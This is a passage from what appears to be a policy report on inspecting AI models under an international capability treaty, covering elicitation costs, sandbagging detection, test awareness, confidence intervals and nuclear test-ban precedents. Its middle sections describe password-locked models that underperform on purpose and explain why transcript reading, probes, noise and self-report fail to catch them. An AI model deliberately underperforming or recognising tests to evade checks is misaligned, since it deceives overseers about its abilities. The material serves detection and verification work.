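At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Testing a reference model as well, and running both models in two harnesses, would raise this to $20,000. The 480 tests a year in the earlier sampling example would then cost up to $9.6 million. Harder tests cost more, as the $220,000 spent on the Erdős problems shows.

Time may limit inspectors more than money does. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems took between 5 and 84 hours, and extra chips do little to speed up an attempt in which each step depends on the last. If inspectors have to double the budget several times, a five-day visit will be too short.

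Skilled staff are harder to provide than computing power. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), people can help a model past refusals and technical breakdowns unrelated to the ability being tested, but doing so is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Inspectors could run most tasks automatically and have specialists work on the failures. If a model failed 40 of 100 tasks and one specialist spent three hours on each failure, the work would take about three weeks.

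The team would need software engineers to adapt the harness and experts in each field the limit covers, such as security researchers. It would also have to keep up with new methods. Epoch AI, for instance, hopes to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics on its set of open problems (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

### Whether a test can show that an ability is missing

Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing of this kind cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out its full ability. Further training, a new harness or a new way of interacting with the model might let it succeed where it failed before. Models can also learn from material they receive during use, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a task might pick up the missing skills from the right documents. Finally, testers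 cannot check for dangers they have not thought of.

The argument is sound, but inspectors in other fields cannot prove an absence either, and governments still act on their reports. A score that stays flat across several harnesses while the budget grows tenfold is much better evidence of a real limit than one failed run. But nobody can say how much better, and the jump from 5% to 100% with GPT-4 Turbo shows how large the error can be.

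It is unclear whether tests miss less of newer models' ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain less than older ones when a fixed budget is split among ten separate attempts, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the split. But AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a test with a small budget underestimates their ability by more.

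Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit. They also expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not a state, so this helps less with a treaty, where the inspected state holds the model. The state's engineers may have worked with the model for a year, while the inspectors have a few weeks.

### Comparison with a reference model

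Whether a treaty needs an upper bound depends on the form of its limit. If the limit is a margin over a reference model, inspectors only have to measure the difference between two models. Let *A* be the best score the host could get from its model and *G* the elicitation gap, so that the inspectors' score is *A* − *G*. With *A*ᵣ and *G*ᵣ as the same quantities for the reference model, the difference they measure is

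(*A* − *A*ᵣ) − (*G* − *G*ᵣ).

If the inspectors underestimate each model's ability by 20 points, the errors cancel, and they can measure the difference between the models correctly without knowing how capable either one is.

Even with equal effort, however, tests may fall further short of one model's full ability than another's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range, because newer models often show their advantage only at high budgets. At maximum effort, a harness that preserved reasoning and condensed histories raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by about 36, although the two figures come from different sets of games. A comparison on the Standard harness alone would therefore probably understate Astra's lead. Unequal conditions can also exaggerate a lead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that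 many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

The parties would also have to define effort. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so the same budget buys about half as many. Past effort also affects the comparison. If the reference model is an open one that thousands of people have used for a year, inspectors will know its best prompts and harness, while the host's model will be new to them. The tests will then underestimate the host's model by more than the reference model, which favours the host. Inspectors could reduce this bias by adapting the harness to each model and allowing extra time for the unfamiliar one.

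If the agreement forbids a dangerous ability outright, a comparison is not enough. The parties could define the limit as a score under an agreed procedure and set it below the level they fear. To decide how far below, they could keep sealed copies of tested models and retest them a year later with newer methods. If scores typically rose by 15 points, the limit should be at least 15 points below the feared level. Some hosts would then have to stop using models that could never reach that level, and they would object.

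## Detecting deliberate underperformance

Larger budgets and better harnesses help when a model fails because nobody has found the right way to run it, but they may not help at all if the model is sandbagging. Matching hashes to prove that inspectors have the right model doesn't help either, because a model can underperform in a test and serve users at full strength with the same weights.

### The host or the model

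A host can instruct or train a model to do badly on tests and well at work. A model might also underperform without the host's involvement, but it would have to recognise the test, have learned in training to avoid a high score, and fail convincingly. Treaty inspectors should mainly expect underperformance that the host has arranged, because a host with a forbidden model wants to keep it, controls the weights and has months to prepare for a visit. An honest host would want to know about a model that underperforms on its own as much as the inspectors would.

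Hosts can also hide an ability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer that tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model may only suppress it. The host would then tell inspectors in good faith that the model cannot do the task. A low score looks the same in all these cases, so inspectors need methods that work whoever is responsible.

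Chinese researchers already test for sandbagging. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 Chinese and Western models and treats sandbagging as a form of strategic deception. For strategic deception, most models were in the lab's green zone, which allows routine deployment, but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards.

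### The auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic reported an unusually realistic trial of sandbagging detection. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning puzzles, programming, science questions, a hacking exercise and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored far below their ability on at least one test unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd behaviours that the red team had added to make them look suspicious.

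A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had the weights of all five, plus Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew was not sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Nobody told the blue team its results between the phases.

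The percentages in the table are the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking exercise only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
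| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly without training and two of five with training. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Tossing a coin would classify 2.5 models correctly on average, and one or none about 19% of the time. The game therefore doesn't prove that the blue team's methods are worse than guessing, but no government could base an accusation on them.

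Yew was a copy of the blue team's reference model, padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes for deception.

The rules made the blue team's task harder than a real inspection by barring it from working out which public models the five came from and from comparing the five with each other. Treaty inspectors could do both. But the rules also made it easier by stopping the red team from training its models to fool an examination of their internals, which a state would certainly try. In an easier practice game, with cruder sandbagging and no odd habits in the honest models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours and accused no honest ones.

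### Transcripts, prompts and internals

Reading transcripts did not reveal Cedar's deliberate underperformance because its mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. The same method made honest models appear to be underperforming on purpose. An AI tool that helped read the transcripts flagged Baobab partly because Baobab's score of 49.9% was close to 50%.

The blue team also tried sixteen system prompts (standing instructions to the model), including Bible verses, hoping that sandbagging models would improve more than honest ones. Some honest models improved more than Cedar. The prompts that helped varied from model to model, so the team could not use the reference model to judge how much improvement was normal.

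Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss look for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right and has less than a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer. Anyone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. The check would also miss a model that imitates a weaker one, since the weaker model usually scores above chance.

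Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to ordinary Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six.

The models' internals gave the most useful evidence in the first phase. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in the values a model computes as it runs. The blue team trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes gave raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to the double negatives that Baobab and Oak overused. The blue team found no clean way to correct for this and didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*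 (2026) reports that later work has found that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging and so raise a score. On tests where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise averaged 1.09 times its score without noise. On tests where a model was performing well, the average was 1.04 times, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

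### Training on one correct solution

Training worked much better. The blue team trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude solving a task and kept the version with the highest test score. This restored Cedar's full performance. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercise, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

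The solution used for training had to come from the right kind of task. Cedar held back broadly, and training it on a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercise and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak held back only on the hacking exercise, and training it on puzzles or programming did not change its score on that exercise. The blue team took this as a sign of honesty and lowered its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. Inspectors would therefore need a correct solution for every kind of task that the limit covers.

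Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 points on some of the puzzles. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can repeat the moves in the example.

Part of such a gain may be luck. In a test with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If inspectors test ten versions of a model and keep the best, chance alone could raise the score by about 8 points, or less if the versions give mostly the same answers. Inspectors can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the version and the other half to score it.

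### Removing underperformance without proving it

To prove sandbagging, inspectors would have to show why a model's score rose after training. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password had raised it by only 13, so most of the gain did not come from hidden ability. Baobab, which had hidden nothing, still gained 10 points from training. An inspector who sees only the rise cannot tell how much of it came from hidden ability and how much from new skill.

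Inspectors may not need to distinguish hidden ability from newly learned ability to enforce a capability limit. Suppose the limit is 60%, and a model scores 45% when inspectors arrive and 70% after training on one correct solution. The extra 25 points may have been deliberately concealed or learned from the example. Either way, the host can produce a model that scores 70% at any time with very little work. The agreement could prohibit sites from running any model that scores above 60% after the standard training specified in the annex. Inspectors could then apply the limit without accusing anyone of deception.

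The parties would have to set the limit to account for scores after training, since an honest model that scores 55% might reach 65% after the inspectors' training. If the limit is a margin over a reference model, inspectors can train both models in the same way, and much of the honest gain should cancel out. A host may still object that it never trained its model this way and never intended to. This is a fair objection if the agreement restricts only what a host actually runs, so the drafters would have to state explicitly that it also covers what the host could easily run.

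Proof of sandbagging is still valuable if deceiving inspectors is itself a breach, or if inspectors need to know how far to trust the host's other declarations. Proving it would require much stronger evidence than a rise in score, because a false accusation could seriously damage the agreement.

### How far the result carries over

Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with training may not generalize, because both sandbagging models were built from Llama-3.3-70B and every test had clear right answers. Models locked with a password may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to.

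Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) dealt with some of these doubts in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They tested eleven password-locked models from three families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning drew out the hidden ability in all of them. So did a method that edits a model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights, which recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance on multiple-choice questions. Adding noise failed on all eleven models.

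The edit works by comparing a model's internal values when it answers honestly and when it holds back. Let *h* be the list of values at one layer, *v* the direction (of length one) in which the two cases differ, and *t* the honest reading along that direction. The method replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t* *v*,

which removes the current reading along *v* and puts the honest one in its place. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the reading was about 60% of the way to the honest value, then jumped. This would explain why earlier attempts to nudge models in the right direction had often failed.

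Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction, but each pair needs a case in which the model performs honestly, and inspectors would not have the password to elicit one. They might find honest cases in the logs of ordinary use. They could not prepare a direction in advance, because it depended on how the sandbagging had arisen. The method also failed on one harder type of model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that edits of this kind require access to the weights, and that fine-tuning already works for anyone with that access. The edit is therefore useful to inspectors mainly as a second check on the result of fine-tuning.

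*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) weakens the result. It reports that earlier test models were easy to elicit, and that one built to resist elicitation withstood prompting and light training but gave way to more training. Inspectors should therefore keep training a model until its score stops rising. Because too much training can damage a model and make a low score uninformative, they should also include easy tasks in every round to check for damage.

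The harder problem is getting correct solutions. The blue team copied them from a stronger model, but inspectors testing one of the world's best models may not have a stronger one. Human experts could write solutions to many tasks, and the blue team's results suggest that one good example per kind of task may be enough. If the model occasionally succeeds, inspectors could train it on its own successes. Finke and colleagues also cite work by Ryd and others in which a weaker model supplied both the example solutions and the later feedback. This recovered almost all the hidden performance, though not in models built to resist it.

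If nobody can write a solution but a computer can check one, inspectors could use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that this can fail to draw out a hidden ability, while fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restores it. This is a problem for a treaty, because reinforcement learning is least reliable as a substitute for fine-tuning when inspectors have no examples. For open-ended work such as planning research, even judging the result is difficult.

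Taylor and colleagues warn that training on another model's solutions can also disrupt how a reasoning model works through a problem. If the model's score stays flat or falls after training, inspectors therefore cannot conclude that it was performing at its full ability before.

### Models that recognise a test

A model cannot choose on its own to underperform only on tests unless it can tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, the recognition that a test is under way, is common enough in frontier models to matter. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, putting that recognition into words and acting on it. Developers usually report how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, which can be a poor guide to how often the model recognises a test.

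*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. An inspector who counted only spontaneous mentions would have thought that awareness was falling. The question itself may have prompted the models to say they were being tested, and the detection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model mistakes ordinary work for a test.

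According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. This does not show an increase over the earlier Opus 4.6, because rates from different tests are not comparable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware without revealing it.

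Models' awareness of being tested may well keep rising. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models voice it more after reinforcement learning, including training meant only to make them more capable. The evidence it reviews on how awareness affects behaviour is mixed. One group found that voiced awareness made little difference to how open reasoning models answered benchmarks, while another found that it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested.

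Much of this evidence concerns how well a model behaves, not how capable it is. In a capability test, awareness of being tested would most likely lead a model to suspect a trap and refuse a dangerous task, which inspectors would notice. Scher still lists the lack of evaluation methods that are robust to test-aware models as one reason scores cannot give definitive evidence of compliance.

When models choose to fail, their written reasoning may reveal it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gave wrong answers under prompts designed to make them underperform. In nearly all cases the reasoning contained signs of the decision, and when the experimenters replaced it with reasoning from a normal run, the model answered correctly. But a model that a host has trained to underperform can do so without reasoning about it, which is why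 the blue team learned so little about Cedar from transcripts. Inspectors can therefore reasonably use a model's reasoning to guard against models that sandbag on their own, but they should not rely on it against a host.

### The access inspectors should demand

Inspectors who can only send questions and read answers cannot rule out sandbagging by a determined host. Above all, they should demand the right to train a copy of the model on every kind of task the limit covers. The training could run in the guarded room described earlier, and the example solutions used for training would need to be kept as secret as the test tasks.

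A site built only for inference may not have enough memory for this training. By a common rule of thumb, training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. The group of 128 H100 chips described earlier has about 10 terabytes. Inspectors could instead keep the original weights fixed and train a small add-on, which should fit. Finke and colleagues used this standard technique. If the agreement bans training at such sites, it would need an exception for inspectors.

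Inspectors should test the model with the inputs it normally receives, including the host's standing instructions and the exact format of its tool descriptions. Oak's password was a small difference in formatting that a human reader would easily overlook. Mixing test tasks with real requests from the logs would also make it harder for a model to recognise a test.

The host should let inspectors read the model's full reasoning, not just its answers. Finke and colleagues' resistant model often wrote the correct solution in its reasoning but withheld it from its answer, so an inspector who read both would have caught it. Access to the model's internals is also worth having, but the blue team's experience suggests that inspectors should use probes to decide where to look more closely, not to settle a case.

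The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each, and still ran out of time. At that rate, the 480 tests a year in the earlier sampling example would require about 13 full-time specialists. Frontier models would probably take longer to test than the models in the game.

Many hosts will refuse training access at first, so the agreement should specify what happens when they do. If inspectors could not train the model, a low score should count as inconclusive. A host that considers training too intrusive could ask for the model to be treated as above the limit and apply for approval on that basis.

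## Judging what a high score proves

Even with the right model, a good harness and no sign of sandbagging, inspectors may be unable to tell which side of the limit a model is on. Suppose the limit is 60% and the model solves 55 of 100 tasks. Those tasks are only a sample of the ones inspectors could have set, and another hundred would have given a slightly different score. If a model solves a share *p* of *m* tasks, the usual 95% interval is

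*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*).

If a model scores 55% on 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the test can't show whether the model is below a limit of 60%. For the same score on 1,000 tasks, the interval runs from about 52% to 58%, which puts the model below the limit. Inspectors would need about 380 tasks to bring the upper end down to 60%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) pointed out that published results on question-and-answer tests usually came without such an interval.

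The formula is unreliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. One of its examples is a test of 20 tasks in which models use tools to spell out strings of letters. If a model solved all 20, the formula would give an interval of zero width, implying that the model could never fail. An exact calculation allows for a true success rate as low as 83%. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the results many times. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that most versions missed the true value too often, even with around 50 items. The treaty's annex should therefore name the method of calculation, because otherwise two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

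Repeating each task helps less than it seems to. Let *V* be the variance of the model's success rate from one task to another, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same task. With *k* attempts at each of *m* tasks, the variance of the score is

*V*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)

if inspectors want to know how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind. If they care only about the tasks they used, the first term drops out. Take a model that scores 55% over five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and that solves most tasks either nearly always or nearly never (*V* = 0.20, *W* = 0.0475). An inspector who treated the 500 attempts as 500 separate tasks would get an interval of 51–59% and clear the model. The correct interval is about 53–57% for those 100 tasks and 46–64% for new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*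 (2026) cites a similar result from tests of programming ability, where the pooled interval was about twice too wide for the fixed tasks and twice too narrow for new ones.

The wording of the limit determines which interval applies. For a clause about "the tasks in the annex", the narrow interval is enough. But governments are worried about an ability rather than a score on 100 particular tasks, and inspectors need more tasks, not more attempts at the same ones, to measure that ability more precisely.

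Comparing scores adds further error. If the limit is a margin over a reference model and each model attempts a different set of 100 tasks, the gap between their scores is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Giving both models the same tasks might reduce this to 10. A limit defined by human performance also depends on which humans took the test. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with a 95% lower confidence bound at the 86th. Only five people had taken the test, which contributed about as much uncertainty as the small number of questions.

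The parties also have to decide whether an inconclusive score counts against the host. A model whose true rate is exactly at the 60% limit will score above it about half the time. If inspectors flag a model only when the whole interval is above the limit, the model has to solve about 70 of 100 tasks, or 630 of 1,000, to be flagged. A larger test therefore protects honest hosts and makes it harder to hide a model slightly above the limit.

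### Why most flags could be false

Suppose inspectors test all 400 deployments from the earlier sampling example once. As before, two are forbidden and the test catches 70% of forbidden models, but it wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. On average, it flags 1.4 forbidden models and 19.9 permitted ones, so only about 7% of the roughly 21 flags are correct. Inspectors then give the flagged models a second test, which catches 90% of forbidden models and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones.

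| Stage | Forbidden models still flagged | Permitted models still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 1.4 | 19.9 | 7% |
| After the second, if its errors are independent | 1.26 | 0.2 | 86% |
| After the second, if a tenth of the false flags have a cause that misleads both tests | 1.26 | 2.2 | 37% |
| After the second, if half of them do | 1.26 | 10 | 11% |

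The second test is so effective only because the example assumes that its errors are independent of the first test's. They are unlikely to be independent if the same team uses the same task bank. A model that has seen the tasks in training will do well both times, and a marking program that accepts wrong answers will accept them again. If the host has trained the model to underperform, both tests can miss what it is able to do. The second test should therefore use new tasks by different authors, a different harness and, if possible, another team.

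A second team will be hard to recruit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The two governments may also read the same flags differently. A suspicious government might assume that 40 of the 400 deployments were forbidden, in which case about 61% of the flags from the first test would be real. The number of flags provides a partial check on that assumption. If it were correct, inspectors should expect about 46 flags, so a result of 21 would be strong evidence against it. But they would expect 20 flags from a completely honest host and 21 from a host with two forbidden models, so they could not use the total to tell those two cases apart.

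### Innocent causes of a high score

A score can be high because of luck. Models that inspectors flag for high scores are more likely than others to have been lucky on the first test, so their scores will tend to fall on a second test even if the models haven't changed. Inspectors should judge a flagged model on the second result alone, because averaging the two would keep some of the luck from the first.

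Other causes call for specific checks. Some of them would explain a sudden rise without clearing the model of exceeding a fixed limit.

| Cause | How inspectors can check | Does it clear the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses | No, if the host uses the new harness |
| Leaked tasks | Set new tasks and see whether the score falls | Yes, if the score on new tasks is below the limit |
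| Permitted fine-tuning | Compare the gains with the declared training, and re-run part of it | No, unless the permission also covers the higher ability |
| General progress | Compare the rise with that of other developers' models over the same period | No, though it makes secret research a less likely explanation |

Suppose a host's score rises from 52% to 66% between inspections. If the old model scores 63% in the new harness and the new model scores 54% in the old one, the harness accounts for most of the rise. Inspectors need a sealed copy of the old model and its harness to run this check, so they should require one at every visit.

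If a model scores lower on new tasks than on old ones, the old tasks may have leaked or the new ones may be harder. A reference model helps to tell which. If the host's model falls from 70% on 400 old tasks to 52% on 400 new ones, while the reference model falls only from 50% to 48%, the host's model had probably seen the old tasks. With 100 tasks in each set, chance alone could produce a gap this large between the two drops. A host has little reason to leak tasks that raise its own model's score, so the model more likely saw them by accident, for example in a public copy.

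Fine-tuning usually raises scores more in some subjects than in others. If the host declared that it had trained a model on medical records, a large gain in medicine would be unsurprising, but an equal gain in breaking into networks would need another explanation. General progress is the hardest cause to establish, and it matters mainly if the agreement has a clause on unexplained rises in scores.

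### From a second test to a challenge inspection

As soon as inspectors flag a model, the host should have to preserve the model, its harness and its logs, because the evidence could otherwise be gone within minutes. The inspectors should first repeat the test with new tasks. This would remove most false flags and reveal little more about the host than the original test did.

If the score remains high, inspectors should ask for wider access, which might include reading the model's reasoning and testing it with the host's own tools. They would look for errors in the test as well as signs of a breach, so an honest host would have some reason to agree. But an article in War on the Rocks warns that every additional measure of assurance can expose strategically valuable information, and that better AI analysis will let a rival learn more from data it has already stored. Inspectors therefore have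 good reason to wait until less intrusive steps have failed before taking more intrusive ones.

The next step is to ask for the provenance record, which may show how the host obtained the model and whether an approval covers it. Scher suggests that organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing work, which inspectors could request and compare with the products the organisations have released. Scher expects states to find this easier to accept than resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence because the host chooses what to write down.

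Inspectors should interview staff after reviewing the records, so that they can ask about particular gaps. An engineer may face pressure from the host government. In Scher's proposal, the engineer's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the foreign inspectors, but this would make it harder for the engineer to speak against the host. A confidential channel for whistleblowers would partly make up for this.

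The last step is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that one side names. For searches more generally, Scher suggests requiring approval from an international judge appointed with the host's consent. The judge would need to decide within hours.

Inspectors should report facts and leave it to others to decide whether there was a breach. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides these roles. Its inspectors establish the facts about a specific concern, and its Executive Council, made up of member states, is mainly responsible for the political assessment. A deal between the United States and China would have no such council unless they created one. Each government would probably reach its own verdict, so the agreement should at least define in advance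 what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

### Three or seven inspections a year

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed visits to the sites of suspicious events. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, not technical calculations, about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying the visits would allow. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

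An AI agreement with a fixed quota of follow-up visits would lead to similar bargaining. In the 400-deployment example, seven visits would cover only a third of the flags from the first test. After a second test with independent errors, only one or two flags would remain, and even Khrushchev's three visits would be enough. Better testing could therefore bring the two sides' numbers closer, although it would not remove the fear of spying.

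The comparison with nuclear test monitoring fails in two ways. Seismic stations could detect a suspicious event from abroad, but inspectors usually need the host's cooperation to obtain a score. And a nuclear explosion happens at a fixed place, while a host can delete a model or move it to another site before inspectors arrive.

### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

The closest precedent for a dispute over a measured limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how the United States estimated the yield *q* of a Soviet explosion, in kilotons, from the magnitude *M* of its seismic waves:

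*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction.

American scientists had derived *A* and *B* from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, but the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. Without a correction, Soviet tests therefore looked larger than they were. The United States had seen the same effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. An error of that size would make a 40-kiloton test appear to be at the treaty limit.

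In 1977, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that a correction was necessary but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated accusations of "likely" Soviet violations between 1981 and 1990. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also trace the accusations to a failure to account for geology, and *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* found a large bias in tests from 1976 to 1982. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* takes the opposing view, accusing the Carter administration of adopting the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, which made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons lawful on paper.

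The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods gave central estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. The study attributed this to normal scatter, since half of all tests at exactly the limit should measure above it. Van der Vink directed the study, so it and the 1993 article are not independent sources. But the Reagan administration, which had criticized the study, provided no technical evidence for its criticism when a congressional committee asked for some.

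Officials also misread the uncertainty in seismic estimates, which were accurate to within a factor of two at 95% confidence. The Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", have had a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and that the chance of this happening twice in a row was about 1 in 1,600. A government could misuse an AI test in the same way, by treating the top of a 45–65% interval as the model's likely score.

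The odds of 1 in 1,600 apply only to random errors. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, combining them gives a factor of

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*),

so three methods with a factor of two together have a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods does nothing about a bias they share, such as the effect of the rock. To remove that, the two countries had to calibrate their instruments on explosions of known yield.

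In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in which each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave 155–163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140, below it. American officials insisted that the test had complied with the treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of the joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

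States could prepare for an AI agreement in a similar way. Each side would test the same open models with its own tasks and harness, and the two would compare scores before either accused the other of anything. If one side's tests consistently gave higher scores, both would know how much to correct for. Van der Vink and Paine also mention what negotiators called the "whoops" clause, which allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year. A similar clause could cover a model that an ordinary update pushes just over its limit, provided the host reports it and withdraws the update.

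But a nuclear explosion happens once and has a single true yield, which the testing country can measure by other means, whereas a model's score varies with the harness and the budget. Calibration on open models would also reveal little about a closed model that the host had trained to underperform. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that virtually all experts considered nuclear tests above 10 kilotons easy to monitor well, even if the other side was trying to cheat. Experts have reached no such consensus about capability tests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron readings, but an AI model gives off no comparable signal.

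Even perfect measurements might not have ended the dispute. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Both writers clearly favoured a ban, but a former defence official described much the same strategy after leaving the Reagan administration. A government that regrets an AI agreement could use the same strategy by challenging the test harness every time a test flags a model.

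### A right that no state has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to accept challenge inspections, whose only purpose is to establish facts about possible non-compliance. The inspected state may protect sensitive installations, but it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that it has complied. Trapp notes that only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block such an inspection, so a few allies of the accused state cannot stop it.

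No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use this right against a violator backed by a great power. After a chemical attack in Syria in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. According to Trapp, most lesser problems were resolved through clarification, technical help and deadlines, and this worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria divided the member states.

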